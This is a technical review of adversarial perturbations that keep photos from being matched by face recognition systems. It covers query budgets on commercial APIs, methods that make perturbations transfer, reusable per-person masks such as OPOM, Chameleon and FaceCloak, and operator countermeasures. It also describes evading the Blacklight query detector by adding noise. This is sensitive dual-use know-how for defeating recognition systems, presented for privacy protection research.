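The last column uses the default limit that AWS's *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas* appears to give for CompareFaces in most regions. An unofficial list, AWS Fundamentals' *AWS Amazon Rekognition Service Limits*, gives a limit of 100 per second, which matches the official figure for the largest regions. Microsoft's *Azure Face service quotas and limits* lists limits of 10 calls per second for a paid account and 20 per minute for a free one. At the free rate, 10,000 queries take more than eight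 hours.

Tuning a single photo usually takes longer than these limits require, because the evolutionary search needs each answer before it can prepare the next version. If each answer takes half a second, 10,000 queries take 83 minutes. A program can use more of the allowed queries by working on many photos at once.

The table also assumes a single reference photo. AWS recommends comparing a picture with several photos of the person to avoid missing a match, and an operator who does so is harder to evade. Testing against five references separately would multiply the cost by five. Since CompareFaces checks every face in the second picture, a collage of the five references might return all five scores for the price of one query.

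Protecting only some of the photos would save money, but in a simulation in *FoggySight*, people who could alter 75% of their photos in a search database were still much easier to find than people who could alter them all.

### Access, exposure and other recognizers

A person cannot buy query access to every recognizer. Clearview AI's system serves governments, so a private person cannot tune a photo on it. The PimEyes website is public but poorly suited to thousands of automated submissions. Nobody can test how a photo will perform in a search company's gallery before the company has copied the photo. The closest test is to search with the altered photo and see whether existing photos of the person appear.

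Sometimes the person can buy access to the same recognizer elsewhere. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) points out that several face recognition services run on Amazon Rekognition or Tencent Cloud and usually disclose this.

A provider may also stop the search. *From Head to Tail* (2025) argues that cloud companies can easily detect large numbers of similar requests. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested this with Blacklight, a defence that looks for near-copies among recent queries. Blacklight detected at least 95% of the runs of each of six older search methods. It also detected more than three quarters of the runs of their own method, but none after they added random noise to the submitted versions. Detection can therefore be avoided, at least in an experiment with images of objects, but an ordinary user would need a program that adds the noise.

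The loss of privacy is harder to avoid. Every comparison sends the service two pictures, one of which is a clear photo of the person. A search that starts from the photo to be protected also sends that photo unaltered in its first query. The evolutionary search starts with noise, but the later versions it sends look almost the same as the photo. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* state that users need an account, so the pictures are linked to a customer.

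Querying the service defeats the purpose if the person wants to hide from the company that runs it. The company receives an unaltered reference photo and a long series of altered photos of the same face, which would be ideal for training a recognizer to withstand such changes. The risk is smaller if the person wants to hide from another customer of the same service.

The finished photo may also protect the person only if the operator applies the threshold used to tune it. A search for the smallest possible change stops once the score is just below that threshold. Suppose the woman from the earlier examples tunes her photo to a score of 79, just below Amazon's default threshold of 80. An operator who reads a ranked list would still find her easily, because in a test by Parlayıcı and colleagues no two different people scored above 10 on Amazon's service. To prevent this, she would have to keep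 lowering the score well past the threshold, which takes more queries or a larger change.

A change only just large enough to prevent a match on one recognizer is also unlikely to prevent one on another. The forehead patch that Kaznacheev and colleagues tuned on ArcFace prevented a match in 80.7% of cases there and 86.4% on FaceNet, but much of its success on FaceNet may come from hiding the forehead, which a faint perturbation does not do. Pasting on a stranger's forehead without any tuning already worked in 68.2% of cases on FaceNet, compared with 5.7% on ArcFace.

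Even the service used to tune a photo can change, and the person would then have to tune the photo again. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* attributes the weak performance of perturbations on Amazon and Face++ to regular updates by the providers.

### Refining or checking a transferred perturbation

These costs are much lower if the program first computes a perturbation on a surrogate and uses queries only to improve it. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tested this on an object classifier, using a search that receives only labels and aims for a chosen wrong one. Starting from a transferred perturbation reduced the average from 10,522 queries to 2,350. Half of the photos needed no more than 12 queries, so the other half averaged about 4,700. At Amazon's price, that is at most about one cent for a photo in the easier half and an average of $4.70 for one in the harder half.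 A sensible program would therefore stop early and let the user decide whether to pay more or leave the photo offline.

The number of photos in an album that need refinement depends on how well the surrogate's perturbations transfer. In *On the (Im)Practicality of Adversarial Perturbation for Image Privacy*, Rajabi, Bobba and colleagues (2021) tested two methods designed to transfer, and reported success rates above 85% and 90%. Their tests included the online service Clarifai. At those rates, at most 75 of 500 photos would need further work. On Amazon's service, Parlayıcı and colleagues found a best result of 74%, which would leave 130 photos. Using 1,000 queries on each of those would cost $130, and some might still fail.

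Queries are most useful for checking whether a perturbation worked, which people otherwise cannot tell. Comparing each of 500 photos once costs 50 cents, and checking them on a second service at a similar price costs another 50 cents. The score also shows how wide the margin is. A pass applies only to the tested services in their current versions, but a photo that still matches on Amazon's service needs a stronger perturbation or should stay offline. Checking also exposes much less than a full search, because the woman can use a photo that is already public as the reference and submit only the altered version of the new one, which she was going to publish anyway.

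## Making the perturbation work on models it was not computed against

Perturbations computed with the plain gradient loop often fail to transfer to other models. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the first public version of Fawkes on a series of recognizers, it substantially raised the error rate of only one, the model that Fawkes had used as its surrogate. Researchers have since improved transfer by changing how the loop computes the gradient, which surrogates it uses, and how it distributes the perturbation across the photo.

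### Why a perturbation fits its surrogate

In their survey of protective perturbations, Zhang and colleagues point out that a perturbation computed on one model often misleads another trained independently. The two models must therefore react to some of the same faint patterns, though not all of them. The loop has only the surrogate's gradient, so it cannot distinguish the shared patterns from the rest.

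In the earlier calculation, moving each of the 37,632 colour values by 12 steps in the direction indicated by the surrogate's gradient lowered the similarity by 0.90. Another recognizer has a different gradient, and wherever its sign is the opposite, the same move raises the similarity. If the two gradients are similar in size and agree in sign for 60% of the values, then 60% of the moves lower the similarity and 40% raise it, so the drop shrinks to 0.90 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.18. If they agree for only half of the values, the moves cancel out.

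Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System*, tested what models need to have in common for a perturbation to transfer between them. Their surrogate was trained on CASIA-WebFace (about 494,000 photos). They tested its perturbations on three versions of MobileFaceNet, which differ in their training photos or in their loss, the formula that training minimises. The table shows the drop in the share of recognised photos, in percentage points, with momentum (explained below) and a budget of 16/255.

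| Training of the target model | Everyday photos | Photos taken decades apart | Frontal and profile views |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace, MV-Softmax loss | 48.3 | 43.7 | 30.2 |
| CASIA-WebFace, ArcFace loss | 28.0 | 34.8 | 21.3 |
| MS-Celeb-1M, MV-Softmax loss | 16.3 | 38.3 | 21.5 |

On everyday photos, the perturbations were only a third as effective when the target model was trained on a different collection. On the two harder sets of photos, training the target with a different loss reduced their effectiveness at least as much as training it on different photos. Training set size also confounds the comparison, because MS-Celeb-1M contains about ten million photos and the model trained on it may simply be better, and so harder to mislead with any surrogate.

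On everyday photos, a network's architecture, meaning the way its layers are arranged, made almost no difference among three convolutional networks, which examine a picture through small sliding windows. With the same training photos and the same loss, the perturbations lowered recognition by 16.2 or 16.3 points on MobileFaceNet, GhostNet and TF-NAS-A. They lowered it by only 6.6 points on a Swin Transformer, which is not convolutional and was also the hardest of the four networks to mislead on the other two sets of photos. An operator who switches to a transformer could therefore escape many perturbations without knowing that they exist.

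### Steadier gradients

Several remedies try to make the loop ignore details of the surrogate's gradient that are unlikely to recur in other models. The simplest is momentum. The program keeps a running total m of past gradients and follows its sign instead of the sign of the latest gradient g:

mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + gₜ / ‖gₜ‖₁, and then xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁) ).

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and μ determines how long old gradients continue to count. With momentum, a colour value whose gradient is positive in eight rounds and negative in two tends to keep rising instead of jumping back and forth. The best-known version, MI-FGSM, dates from 2018 and needs no extra passes through the network. In a comparison that Yahn and colleagues tabulated, momentum modestly raised the average success rate on four recognizers, from 45.5% to 50.8%.

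Taking one large step is a way to avoid fitting the surrogate too closely with even less computing, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the test by Zhang, Yi and colleagues, a single step lowered recognition by 31.8 points on the MobileFaceNet model, compared with 16.3 for ten steps with momentum. However, the single step used the full budget of 16, while the ten steps of 1.25 could change a colour value by at most 12.5. In the comparison by Yahn and colleagues, the single step was far behind, at 28.1% on average.

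With random resizing, the program shrinks the photo by a random amount in each round and fills the rest of the frame with a plain border before running the surrogate. A pattern that works only when it falls on particular pixels loses its effect in the next round, so the loop favours patterns that work at many positions and sizes. Translation smoothing has a similar aim. It blurs the gradient before each step, which approximates averaging the gradient over many slightly shifted copies of the photo without running the surrogate on those copies.

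| Remedy | Four recognizers, average (Parlayıcı and colleagues) | MobileFaceNet trained on MS-Celeb-1M (Zhang, Yi and colleagues) | Face++ (Zhang, Yi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 38.3% | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Translation smoothing | 46.8% | 7.6% | 15.1% |
| Random resizing | 64.3% | 22.7% | 28.6% |

Random resizing helped in all three tests, although part of the gain in the first column may come from preparing the photo for a different crop rather than a different model. Translation smoothing helped in one study and hurt in the other. Image size may explain the difference. Parlayıcı and colleagues altered photos of 256 by 256 pixels, while Zhang, Yi and colleagues worked on much smaller face crops, where the same amount of blur covers more of the face. Developers who borrow translation smoothing from research on ordinary image classifiers should therefore test it on faces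 first.

Another option, which takes more computation, is to average the gradient over several altered copies in every round. Zhang, Yi and colleagues tried a method of this kind, using copies with scaled-down colour values. On Face++, it reached 50.4%, more than twice the rate for momentum alone. But each copy needs its own forward and backward pass, so with five copies, 50 rounds take 250 of each. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, notes that many recent methods gain their strength this way and need more computation as a result. This makes them poorly suited to phones, on which the original 50 rounds are already slow.

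### Several surrogates, and which ones

A program can also average the gradients of several surrogates, which favors patterns that affect all of them over patterns that affect only one. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) tested sets of four, six and eight surrogates on general image classifiers, and every method it compared became more successful as the number grew.

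The choice of models can matter as much as their number. Yahn and colleagues list results for OPOM, an older method that computes one mask per person on a single surrogate. The masks prevented identification on MobileNet in 79.2% of cases when the surrogate was ArcFace and in 54.8% when it was CosFace. CosFace was the better surrogate against three of the six target models (ArcFace, SFace and CosFace itself) and the worse one against the other three. A person who doesn't know the target model can't use these results to choose between them.

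Chow and colleagues propose a way to choose surrogate models without knowing the target. Chameleon, their system for computing a reusable mask, selects surrogates that make different mistakes on unaltered photos. The reasoning is that two models that fail on the same photos probably rely on the same features, so the second adds little to the first.

The program first lists the validation photos that each model fails to recognise. It then considers every possible team of a given size and treats each member in turn as the focal model. Taking only the photos that the focal model got wrong, it measures how far the other members' errors coincide with those of the focal model. If λ is this degree of overlap, the diversity of a team T with S members is

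d(T) = (1/S) · Σ [ 1 − λ(T; F) ],

where the sum runs over the members F. For example, suppose that model A fails on 100 photos. Model B fails on 15 of these and model C on 70. A and B then form a more diverse team than A and C, provided that B's own failures show a similar pattern.

To test the criterion, Chow and colleagues took eight models, which form 28 pairs, computed masks with each pair and measured the protection on models outside it. The pair with the highest diversity gave the strongest protection, more than 20% stronger than that of a randomly selected pair. A tool's developer has to choose the pair only once and can do so without computing any masks, using only a record of which photos each model gets wrong. The choice adds no computation for users, because the tool still runs two surrogates. However, the evidence comes from a single pool of models and from masks computed for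 a person rather than for a photo.

Surrogates with the same architecture can make different mistakes if they are trained differently. Zhang, Yi and colleagues obtained some of their best results by combining two such surrogates.

### Coarse patterns instead of fine noise

A picture can be described as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes of brightness (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). Zhang, Yi and colleagues split face crops into 112 frequency bands, removed one band at a time and measured how much worse a recognizer became. The lowest 20 bands contributed most, and bands 20 to 40 also contributed clearly. JPEG compression, which websites apply to many uploads, mainly weakened the bands above 50. A perturbation in the low and middle bands would therefore alter what recognizers use and survive compression.

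A perturbation can be computed as usual and then filtered to remove its fine detail, but this also removes part of its effect. In a test without JPEG compression, Zhang, Yi and colleagues found that filtered perturbations were less effective than unfiltered ones against an object classifier. On faces, Parlayıcı and colleagues allowed only patterns coarse enough to fit a grid of 64 by 64 points, and protection fell from 38.4% to 31.5% on average.

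Zhang, Yi and colleagues instead changed the surrogate so that its gradient would consist of coarser patterns in the first place. They used adversarial training, which confronts a model with perturbed photos while it learns:

minimise over θ the average of [ max J( f(x + δ), y ) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ 4 ].

θ stands for the model's weights, J is the training loss and y is the person's identity. For each training photo, the inner part finds the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. A model trained this way stops relying on fine patterns that are easy to manipulate, so perturbations computed on it must use broader patterns. A second surrogate, trained for less time and with changes of at most 1, supplies the middle bands. The program follows the sign of the combined gradient, in which the second surrogate has a weight of 0.6.

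On the MobileFaceNet model trained on MS-Celeb-1M, the loop with momentum reached 16.3% with the ordinary surrogate, 44.3% with the first adversarially trained one and 78.8% with both. On the Swin Transformer, the figures were 6.6%, 40.4% and 71.6%. On Face++, using both raised the rate from 23.3% to 61.2%. Some of the gain from the second model may come from having two surrogates rather than from the middle frequencies, since the experiment changes both at once.

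This remedy suits ordinary users unusually well because the compute-intensive training happens once, on the developer's computer, and the user's device then runs two surrogates, fewer than many other tools use. But it still needs a large perturbation budget. At 8/255, the two surrogates together achieved 28.9% on the same MobileFaceNet model, and adding random resizing and mixing in pieces of other pictures raised this only to 35.4%.

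### Spending the budget on the face

Raising the budget is the crudest way to improve transfer. Parlayıcı and colleagues tried it with the momentum loop. They tested on recognizers left out of the calculation and prepared the photos as a deployed system would. Protection was about 0.5% with a budget of 8/255, 14% with 12/255, 37% with 16/255 and 91% with 32/255. A change of 8/255 is too small to notice, but it gave almost no protection against unknown models in this test, and reliable protection took a budget four times as large.

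Much of an evenly spread budget is wasted, because the recognizer crops away the background and relies on some parts of the face more than on others. Parlayıcı and colleagues kept the average limit at 16/255 but allowed larger changes near the centre of the face and smaller ones towards the edges of the photo. Protection rose from 38.4% to 86.0%. But the limit at the centre rose to 32/255, so the face, where people are more likely to look, could change twice as much.

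SSM-Attack, which the same three researchers presented in 2026, uses a neural network to distribute the budget. The network predicts a separate limit for each pixel of the photo, and the loop then searches for a perturbation within these limits. On 300 photos, SSM-Attack achieved 82.5% protection on average over four left-out recognizers. A version with an even budget achieved 72.5%, and the plain momentum loop 20.5%. The allocation therefore accounts for about ten points of the 62-point lead over the momentum loop, and the rest must have other causes. Running the extra network adds little time per photo, but an app has to store it.

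Yahn and colleagues set the limits by simpler rules in FaceCloak, their tool for making a reusable mask. The limit is 32/255 in boxes around the eyes, nose and mouth, and in areas with much fine detail, where noise is harder to see. Elsewhere it is 8/255 or 12/255, depending on the test. The boxes improved protection more than either of two other additions they tested. Such rules need only a landmark detector, which any face recognition pipeline already includes.

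### What an average over four recognizers hides

Many studies compare methods using CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the same four recognizers. They usually compute the perturbation on three of the recognizers and test it on the fourth. Yahn and colleagues took figures for 18 earlier methods from a previous paper and added results for their own method. The table shows nine of these 19 methods. The figures depend on a test procedure that Parlayıcı and colleagues dispute.

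| Method | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | MobileFace | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (the plain loop) | 41.9% | 63.2% | 19.6% | 57.3% | 45.5% |
| MI-FGSM (momentum) | 46.5% | 70.6% | 27.1% | 58.9% | 50.8% |
| TI-DIM (smoothing, resizing, momentum) | 35.1% | 62.4% | 13.7% | 52.8% | 41.0% |
| TIP-IM | 41.3% | 57.3% | 39.1% | 49.6% | 46.8% |
| DiffProtect | 58.6% | 79.3% | 24.7% | 75.9% | 59.6% |
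| CLIP2Protect | 47.6% | 81.0% | 42.6% | 73.6% | 61.2% |
| DiffAM (make-up from a diffusion model) | 65.1% | 89.7% | 63.0% | 84.5% | 75.6% |
| Adv-CPG (a newly generated portrait) | 77.0% | 88.7% | 63.5% | 88.0% | 79.3% |
| FaceCloak | 73.5% | 95.0% | 65.5% | 97.5% | 82.9% |

PGD's average of 45.5% is a poor guide to its performance on any of the four recognizers. It worked on almost two thirds of the photos against IRSE50 but fewer than one in five against FaceNet. Averages can also hide differences between methods. CLIP2Protect and DiffProtect are less than two points apart overall, but CLIP2Protect is 18 points better on FaceNet and DiffProtect is 11 points better on IR152.

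All 19 methods had their lowest rate on FaceNet. IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace belong to one family and take crops of 112 by 112 pixels, while FaceNet is from outside that family and takes 160 by 160. When one of the first three is the target, two of the surrogates are from its own family, but none of the surrogates is from FaceNet's. An operator's unknown model is more likely to be unrelated to the surrogates, as FaceNet is, so the FaceNet results are probably the best guide for a person posting a photo, yet they make up only a quarter of the average.

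People whose photos may end up with several operators need protection on every model at once. The lowest rate in each row of the table is only an upper limit on the share of photos that achieve this, because the table does not show whether the same photos failed on each model. At most 63.0% of photos succeeded on all four models with DiffAM, and at most 19.6% with PGD. These rates count photos that matched a different person, and such photos may still match their owner.

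The generative methods score highest in the table, but they change the photo in ways that a pixel budget does not limit, such as adding make-up. FaceCloak beats the older pixel methods at least partly because it allows changes of up to 32/255 on the most important parts of the face. Much of the apparent improvement in transfer therefore comes from larger or better-placed changes.

### Recognizers that appear later

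All these tests use recognizers that already exist, but the perturbation in a copied photo has to work on future ones too. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues examined two ways an operator could defeat this protection. The operator can train a recognizer on protected photos or wait until somebody publishes a better one.

They used FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each run, they picked one celebrity as the user and perturbed all of that person's gallery photos with Fawkes or LowKey at the strongest setting. For each of the person's clean test photos, they then searched for the nearest gallery photo. The results are averages over 20 users. On WebFace, an ordinary recognizer, 8% of searches failed for unprotected users, and 55% to 77% failed for users of the tools.

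#### Training on protected photos

Anyone can run Fawkes and LowKey, including the operator of a face recognition system. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues perturbed the photos of 265 other celebrities and trained WebFace for 500 short steps to recognise each of them from both clean and perturbed pictures. Afterwards, the tools gave no protection, as the search failed no more often for their users than for the average person. An operator can do this using only the tools' output, without knowing how they work.

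This training can also happen by accident. Some people forget to perturb a few of their photos, or friends post unperturbed ones. A scraped collection then contains both kinds of photo under the same name, and a model trained on it learns to treat them alike.

The operator can also filter out the perturbed photos and keep any clean ones. A small network, trained on perturbed and clean photos of 25 people, found 99.8% of the perturbed photos of 20 other people, with 99.8% precision. A detector trained only on Fawkes found LowKey's perturbations just as well, while one trained on LowKey found 43.9% of Fawkes's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that the police might take a particular interest in people who have visibly tried to avoid recognition.

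A tool could make this harder by using a different secret random value for each user, so that training on one person's perturbations would not help against another's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe designing such a tool as an open problem, and the tool would still not stop an operator who waits for newer face recognition models.

#### Waiting for a better model

Fawkes version 1.0, released in April 2021, uses a newer surrogate. Every search failed when the recognizer was that surrogate, and the perturbations also transferred to VGG-Face, FaceNet and ArcFace. They did not work on MagFace, which had appeared a month before the release, or on a recognizer that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built from CLIP.

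The update did little to protect people who had already posted photos perturbed with the old version, because a search could still match those photos. When half of a user's photos carried the old perturbation and half the new one, only 6% of searches failed, even on the surrogate that version 1.0 had defeated completely.

LowKey held up better and still worked on MagFace. Its failure on CLIP is less clear-cut than it sounds. The original CLIP model recognised 83% of clean photos correctly and failed on 29% under LowKey. Training it on faces raised its accuracy above 95%, but most of its resistance to LowKey disappeared. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then blended the weights of the two versions:

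θ = 0.6 · θ_trained + 0.4 · θ_original.

The blend recognised 92% of clean photos and failed on 16% of those protected with LowKey. That is twice its normal failure rate, but still too low to offer much protection. An operator who just waited for a more accurate recogniser would have ended up with MagFace or the fully trained CLIP model, and LowKey would have remained largely effective. Finding the right blend seems to require testing on protected photos, so the operator would have to do more than wait.

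The operator can use such a model without losing accuracy. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues combined MagFace with a more resistant recognizer and used the second one only when MagFace was unsure, which happened for fewer than 2% of clean photos. The combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone and resisted the perturbations.

One test of how transfer changes over a longer period used object classifiers, because many are available from different years. Perturbations with a budget of 16/255 were computed on four models from 2015 and earlier, then tested on later models.

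| Model | Published | Correct on clean pictures | Correct on perturbed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | November 2016 | 79% | 15% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 82% | 26% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The perturbations eliminated about nine tenths of the 2015 model's correct answers and about three tenths of the 2020 model's. The effect did not decline steadily, since the 2018 model resisted better than the 2019 one, perhaps because its developers had first trained it on a much larger collection of photos. Later models seem to resist because of differences in how they were built and trained, which a model's date indicates only roughly.

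Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that their face tests may have made the operator's work easier by using well-curated photos and only one protected person at a time. But they counted a search as failed whenever the closest match was wrong, although the police could look through 50 candidates.

In a 2026 test, Parlayıcı and colleagues computed perturbations on surrogates from 2016 to 2019 and tried them on three newer recognizers trained on larger collections of faces. When the photos were prepared as in a deployed system, the momentum loop protected only 1.9% of them and SSM-Attack 35.1%. Most of this shortfall came from a mismatch in how the program and the recognizers cropped and resized the face. When the calculation included this alignment step, SSM-Attack protected 83.9% of the photos on the same three recognizers. Old surrogates can therefore produce perturbations that work on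 newer models, at least against an operator who has not trained on such perturbations.

Such an operator is still harder to defend against, because the tool's output is public and the posted photos cannot change. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues add that an operator can avoid perturbed photos altogether by using photos from before the first tools appeared. Even a perturbation that transferred to every future model would therefore not protect people who already had unperturbed photos online by then.

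## Reusing a mask or training a generator to cut the cost

Computing a new perturbation at every upload keeps people waiting, so several research groups do the slow calculation in advance. Some compute a single mask for a person and apply it to all of that person's photos. Others train a neural network on many faces so that it can perturb a new photo in one forward pass. Both methods reduce the wait to a fraction of a second. The slow calculation still has to run, usually on a server or a developer's computer. A reused mask also gives operators new ways to undo the protection.

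### One mask for all of a person's photos

To get a mask that works on many photos, the program computes it on several photos x₁ … xₙ of the same person at once. It looks for the mask δ that will

maximise (1/n) · Σᵢ D( f(A(xᵢ) + δ), Rᵢ ), subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every colour value j.

Rᵢ is the reference that photo i should move away from, which in the simplest version is the embedding of the unaltered photo. The gradient loop works as before, except that the program averages the gradients of several photos in each round before it changes the mask. A change that helps on one photo and hurts on the others therefore cancels out. A single mask can work on several photos because alignment puts the eyes, nose and mouth at nearly the same positions in every crop.

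The photo also has to move away from the person's other photos, so in *OPOM*, Zhong and Deng (2022) tried references that describe the whole person. One is the average embedding of the person's photos. Another is the affine hull of the embeddings, the set of all their weighted averages whose weights add up to 1, including negative weights. A third is the convex hull, which allows no negative weights and so contains only mixtures that lie between the actual photos. With either hull, the program finds the nearest point in the set in every round and pushes the photo away from it.

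Zhong and Deng made each mask from at most ten photos, using 16 rounds and a budget of 8/255. They tested each mask on five other photos of the same person, using the masked photo as the probe. The gallery contained one clean photo of the person and 10,000 distractors. The table shows how often the closest match was somebody else, averaged over six target models, with ArcFace as the surrogate. The last column shows the results when the program also uses momentum and randomly switches off some of the surrogate's internal signals in each round.

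| Reference | Basic loop | With momentum and random switching |
|---|---|---|
| Each photo's own original | 71.1% | 82.1% |
| Average embedding | 75.7% | 83.4% |
| Affine hull | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Convex hull | 76.5% | 83.5% |

The convex hull is the best reference in the basic loop, but the choice of reference hardly matters once the program uses the two transfer techniques. On a second collection of photos, all of celebrities, the convex hull still led the simplest reference by about four points. Computing the mask for one particular person matters far more than the choice of reference. A single mask computed on everyone's photos worked in only 46% of cases in the basic loop.

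The masks tend to fail on photos that differ greatly from the ones used to compute them, such as when the head is turned, the light is unusual or something covers part of the face. In Zhong and Deng's comparison, separate perturbations for each photo also protected better on average. Reusing a mask therefore weakens protection even if the operator of the face recognition system takes no countermeasures.

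#### Chameleon

Chameleon, a system by Chow and colleagues, compares each masked photo with its original. It measures the angle between their embeddings, averages over two surrogates and adds a penalty if the photo changes too visibly. More importantly, it rescales the mask to the size of the face in each photo, rounds its values and resizes the result for the surrogate. This prepares the mask for the processing that a posted photo will go through. In their tests, such processing could lower OPOM's success rate by 33%.

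They masked all the gallery photos of ten celebrities, 100 to 145 per person, and searched the gallery with unmasked photos (probes). On six recognizers that Chameleon had not used, the closest match was somebody else for an average of 90.7% to 97.4% of probes. The test is demanding because a probe can match any gallery photo, and Chameleon computed the mask without using about a fifth of them. But there were only 123 probes, so a single one could change a person's rate by six to nine percentage points. The perturbation budget was also about 16/255, twice what Zhong and Deng allowed in their experiments.

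#### Protego

OPOM and Chameleon use flat masks, which fit best when the person looks straight at the camera. Protego, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Protego*, describe, bends the mask to follow the head. It stores the mask as a texture on a standard flattened face, in which each position stands for a particular spot such as the tip of the nose. Protecting a photo takes three steps:

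1. A detector finds the face.
2. A neural network estimates which spot on the standard face each pixel shows.
3. The program looks up the texture's value for that spot and applies it to the pixel.

If the woman from the earlier examples turns her head, the part of the mask for her left eye moves with the eye. The program can calculate gradients through the lookup, so it computes the texture from photos taken at many angles.

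Bending the mask improves its appearance more than its protection. In Protego's hardest test, where both probe and gallery photos carried masks, 18.1% of the top search results showed the right person when the masks were bent, compared with 20.5% when they were flat. Protego's larger advantage in that test comes from changing the objective so that masked photos are dissimilar to each other.

### FaceCloak: a mask from one photo

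FaceCloak needs only one photo of the person. Yahn and colleagues developed it because some users have few photos and others do not want to hand over many. The program computes the photo's ArcFace embedding and passes it to Arc2Face, which generates new pictures of a face with that embedding. Eight synthetic pictures with different expressions, lighting and poses then replace a personal photo collection.

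Next, the program searches a gallery for two anchors, the face most similar to the person, G⁺, and the least similar face, G⁻. It computes the mask that will

minimise (1/8) · Σᵢ [ ‖f(sᵢ + δ) − f(G⁻)‖ − ‖f(sᵢ + δ) − f(G⁺)‖ ],

where s₁ … s₈ are the synthetic pictures. The first term draws the masked pictures towards the least similar face, and the second pushes them away from the most similar one. The reference is thus a lookalike instead of the person's own embedding. The loop runs for only ten rounds, with a step of 2/255.

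In each round, the program also adjusts a weight for each pixel, strengthening the mask where this reduces the loss. It starts the weights at random values and updates them using their own gradient. These learned weights supplement FaceCloak's fixed rules about where larger changes are allowed.

Synthetic pictures seem to be an adequate substitute for real ones. With eight pictures of either kind, real ones gave slightly better protection against the surrogate, but the two kinds worked equally well against other recognizers. Increasing the number of synthetic pictures from two to eight raised average protection from 68.8% to 75.0%, and using 64 raised it only to 75.8%. Protection also rose with the number of rounds, from 37.9% after two to 75.0% after ten, and then levelled off.

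#### Comparison with masks from several photos

The main alternative to FaceCloak is AdvCloak, which Liu, Zhong and colleagues presented in 2023. According to Yahn and colleagues, AdvCloak needs many photos of each user because it first learns perturbations for individual photos and then uses a generative network to combine them into one mask for the person. They compared the two methods on the same 500 people that Zhong and Deng used. With ArcFace as the surrogate, FaceCloak prevented identification in 85.4% of cases on average, and the best version of AdvCloak did so in 79.8%. When success required keeping the person out of the five closest matches, the rates were 79.3% and 71.0%.

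| Target model | FaceCloak | Best AdvCloak version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 90.0% | 81.1% | +8.9 |
| CosFace | 77.2% | 75.8% | +1.4 |
| SFace | 80.5% | 79.0% | +1.5 |
| MobileNet | 82.2% | 83.8% | −1.6 |
| SENet | 85.9% | 80.2% | +5.7 |
| IR50 | 96.9% | 79.0% | +17.9 |

More than half of FaceCloak's lead comes from IR50. On CosFace, SFace and MobileNet, the two methods are nearly equal. The average includes ArcFace, the surrogate used to compute the masks, but excluding it changes little (84.5% against 79.6%).

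Yahn and colleagues gave FaceCloak a nominal budget of 8/255 to match earlier work, but its limit is 32/255 in the boxes and in areas of fine detail. Ten steps of 2/255 add up to 20/255, so many of these pixels probably stay below the higher limit. The extra room still accounts for most of the improvement. Averaged over three surrogates, FaceCloak reached 76.6% without the boxes and other focusing steps, 85.8% with the boxes and 86.8% with all the steps. AdvCloak's best version averaged 79.4%, so FaceCloak was slightly behind when both kept to a uniform budget. That result is still useful because FaceCloak needs only one photo instead of many.

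Yahn and colleagues also copied the rivals' figures from earlier publications. The results they list for OPOM with ArcFace as the surrogate match those that Zhong and Deng report for a different surrogate, trained with the softmax loss. OPOM's actual figures with ArcFace are higher on average but lower on MobileNet, where it reached 70.5% instead of 79.2%. With the two transfer techniques, OPOM averaged 83.5%, within two points of FaceCloak, and it kept its perturbation within 8/255 everywhere. However, some test conditions favoured OPOM, because it used up to ten real photos per person and its gallery held one photo of the person at a time, while FaceCloak's held all the person's other photos.

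On the celebrity collection, FaceCloak led AdvCloak by more, 80.9% to 66.4%. These results also call for caution, because Yahn and colleagues report about 81% for the complete method in one experiment and 87.5% in another without explaining the difference.

### What a mask costs to make and apply

Once the mask exists, the device only has to find the face, rescale the mask and add or subtract it. Chow and colleagues measured 7.6 milliseconds per face for both Chameleon and OPOM, or about four seconds for an album of 500 photos. Protego takes 93 milliseconds per photo on an RTX 4090, or 47 seconds for the album, because the device has to run a network that estimates the shape and position of the face. It would take longer on a phone, which has a much weaker processor.

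The number of passes through the surrogates roughly measures the computation needed to make each mask. The table calculates it as photos × rounds × surrogates, leaving out smaller tasks such as embedding the clean photos.

| Method | Photos of the person | Forward and backward passes for the mask | Time per photo afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPOM | up to 10 | about 160 of each | 0.0076 s |
| Chameleon | 78 to 113 in the tests | about 7,800 to 11,300 of each | 0.0076 s |
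| Protego | 67 to 81 in four examples | nine surrogates in the main test | 0.093 s |
| FaceCloak | 1 | about 80 of each, plus generating eight pictures | one addition per colour value |

Making an OPOM mask takes fewer passes than protecting one photo with LowKey, which needs about 400 forward and 400 backward passes. Making a Chameleon mask takes as many passes as protecting 20 to 28 photos with LowKey, so it saves computation for someone with a large album but not for someone who posts ten photos a year. That person would still wait less at each upload.

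The number of photos Chameleon needs is a bigger obstacle. Chow and colleagues write that it needs a few facial images, but their tests used dozens per person, and they did not show how well the mask works with ten. Many people have a hundred photos of themselves on their phones, but they may not want to collect them and send them to a stranger's server.

All four groups separate making the mask from applying it, and three of them expect to use a server. Zhong and Deng see it as an advantage that the user has to send photos only once. Chow and colleagues would send the finished mask to the user's phone. Yahn and colleagues reduce the user's exposure by asking for a single photo, but the server then holds both a clean photo of the person and the mask that hides their other photos.

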